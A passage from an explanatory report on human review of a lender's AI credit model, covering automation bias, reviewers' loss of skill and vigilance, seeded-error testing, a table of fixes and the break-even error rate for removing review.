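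A trial that shows reviewers the model's output on randomly chosen files and hides it on the rest can misstate the effect of constant use, because habits from one file carry over to the next. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time, reviewers see its output on half of their files, and constant use would make them 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, a long trial would understate the gain in average accuracy from constant use by 8 percentage points. Accuracy would rise because reviewers would follow a mostly correct model more often, but they would also catch fewer of its errors, so the lender has to track the share of errors they catch separately.

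Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping people's access to the model at different times. Even a basic version needs twice as many people as time periods, which is too many for a lender with five reviewers. The lender can still repeat a small seeded test every quarter and after each change to the model.

Loss of skill is plausible, but Wang and Baiocchi call the evidence for it "nascent". In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one user said "my coding skills are getting rusty". Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least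 experienced.

Reviewers may also become less vigilant as the model improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that people are especially likely to miss rare errors, and cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that it costs more to keep supervisors vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. Seeded errors can help by giving reviewers something to find. But they also make errors more common, so the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate for real errors.

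Improving a model can make review harmful even if the reviewers are as good as before. The lender's reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct when the model's error rate is 6.25 per cent. If the error rate among the 1,500 borderline files fell from 15 to 3 per cent, the lender would have 76 wrong decisions with review and 45 without it.

### What to change

| Result | Find out first | Then change |
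|---|---|---|
| Low catch rate | Whether reviewers opened the documents, and whether the errors were visible there | Give them fewer files and more time, tell them the model's true error rate, and schedule practice without the model |
| High false reversal rate | Whether the reversals rest on new facts, and when reviewers made them | Require a second reader, stop reviewing groups of files with few errors, and move complex files away from busy hours |
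| Good results that fade | Whether the model, the applicants or the reviewers changed | Retrain reviewers, or show them the output only where it helps |
| People add nothing | Whether they had any information that the model lacked | Give them that information and test again, or remove the review |

Workload is a sensible place to start when investigating false reversals. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, complexity and fatigue accounted for 38 per cent of the explained variation in how much value loan officers added, compared with 14 per cent for personal ties and targets and 10 per cent for soft information.

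Removing a review needs stronger evidence than a quiet month. Lijo calculates the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it costs 600 minutes later, the threshold is

5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85 per cent.

To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below this, an institution would have to audit 352 outputs and find no errors. His calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. Where they do, as at the lender, it can make sense to stop at a higher error rate.

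If the lender stopped reviewing its 1,500 borderline files, it would free 500 hours a month. It could spend them on appeals, calling applicants whose income fell for no recorded reason, or fixing the data that causes recurring errors. It would still have to meet the legal limits on fully automated decisions and keep people who can override or stop the model. The accountable executive should record why she removed the review, continue the random audits, and set an error rate at which review resumes, such as the break-even rate of 6.25 per cent.
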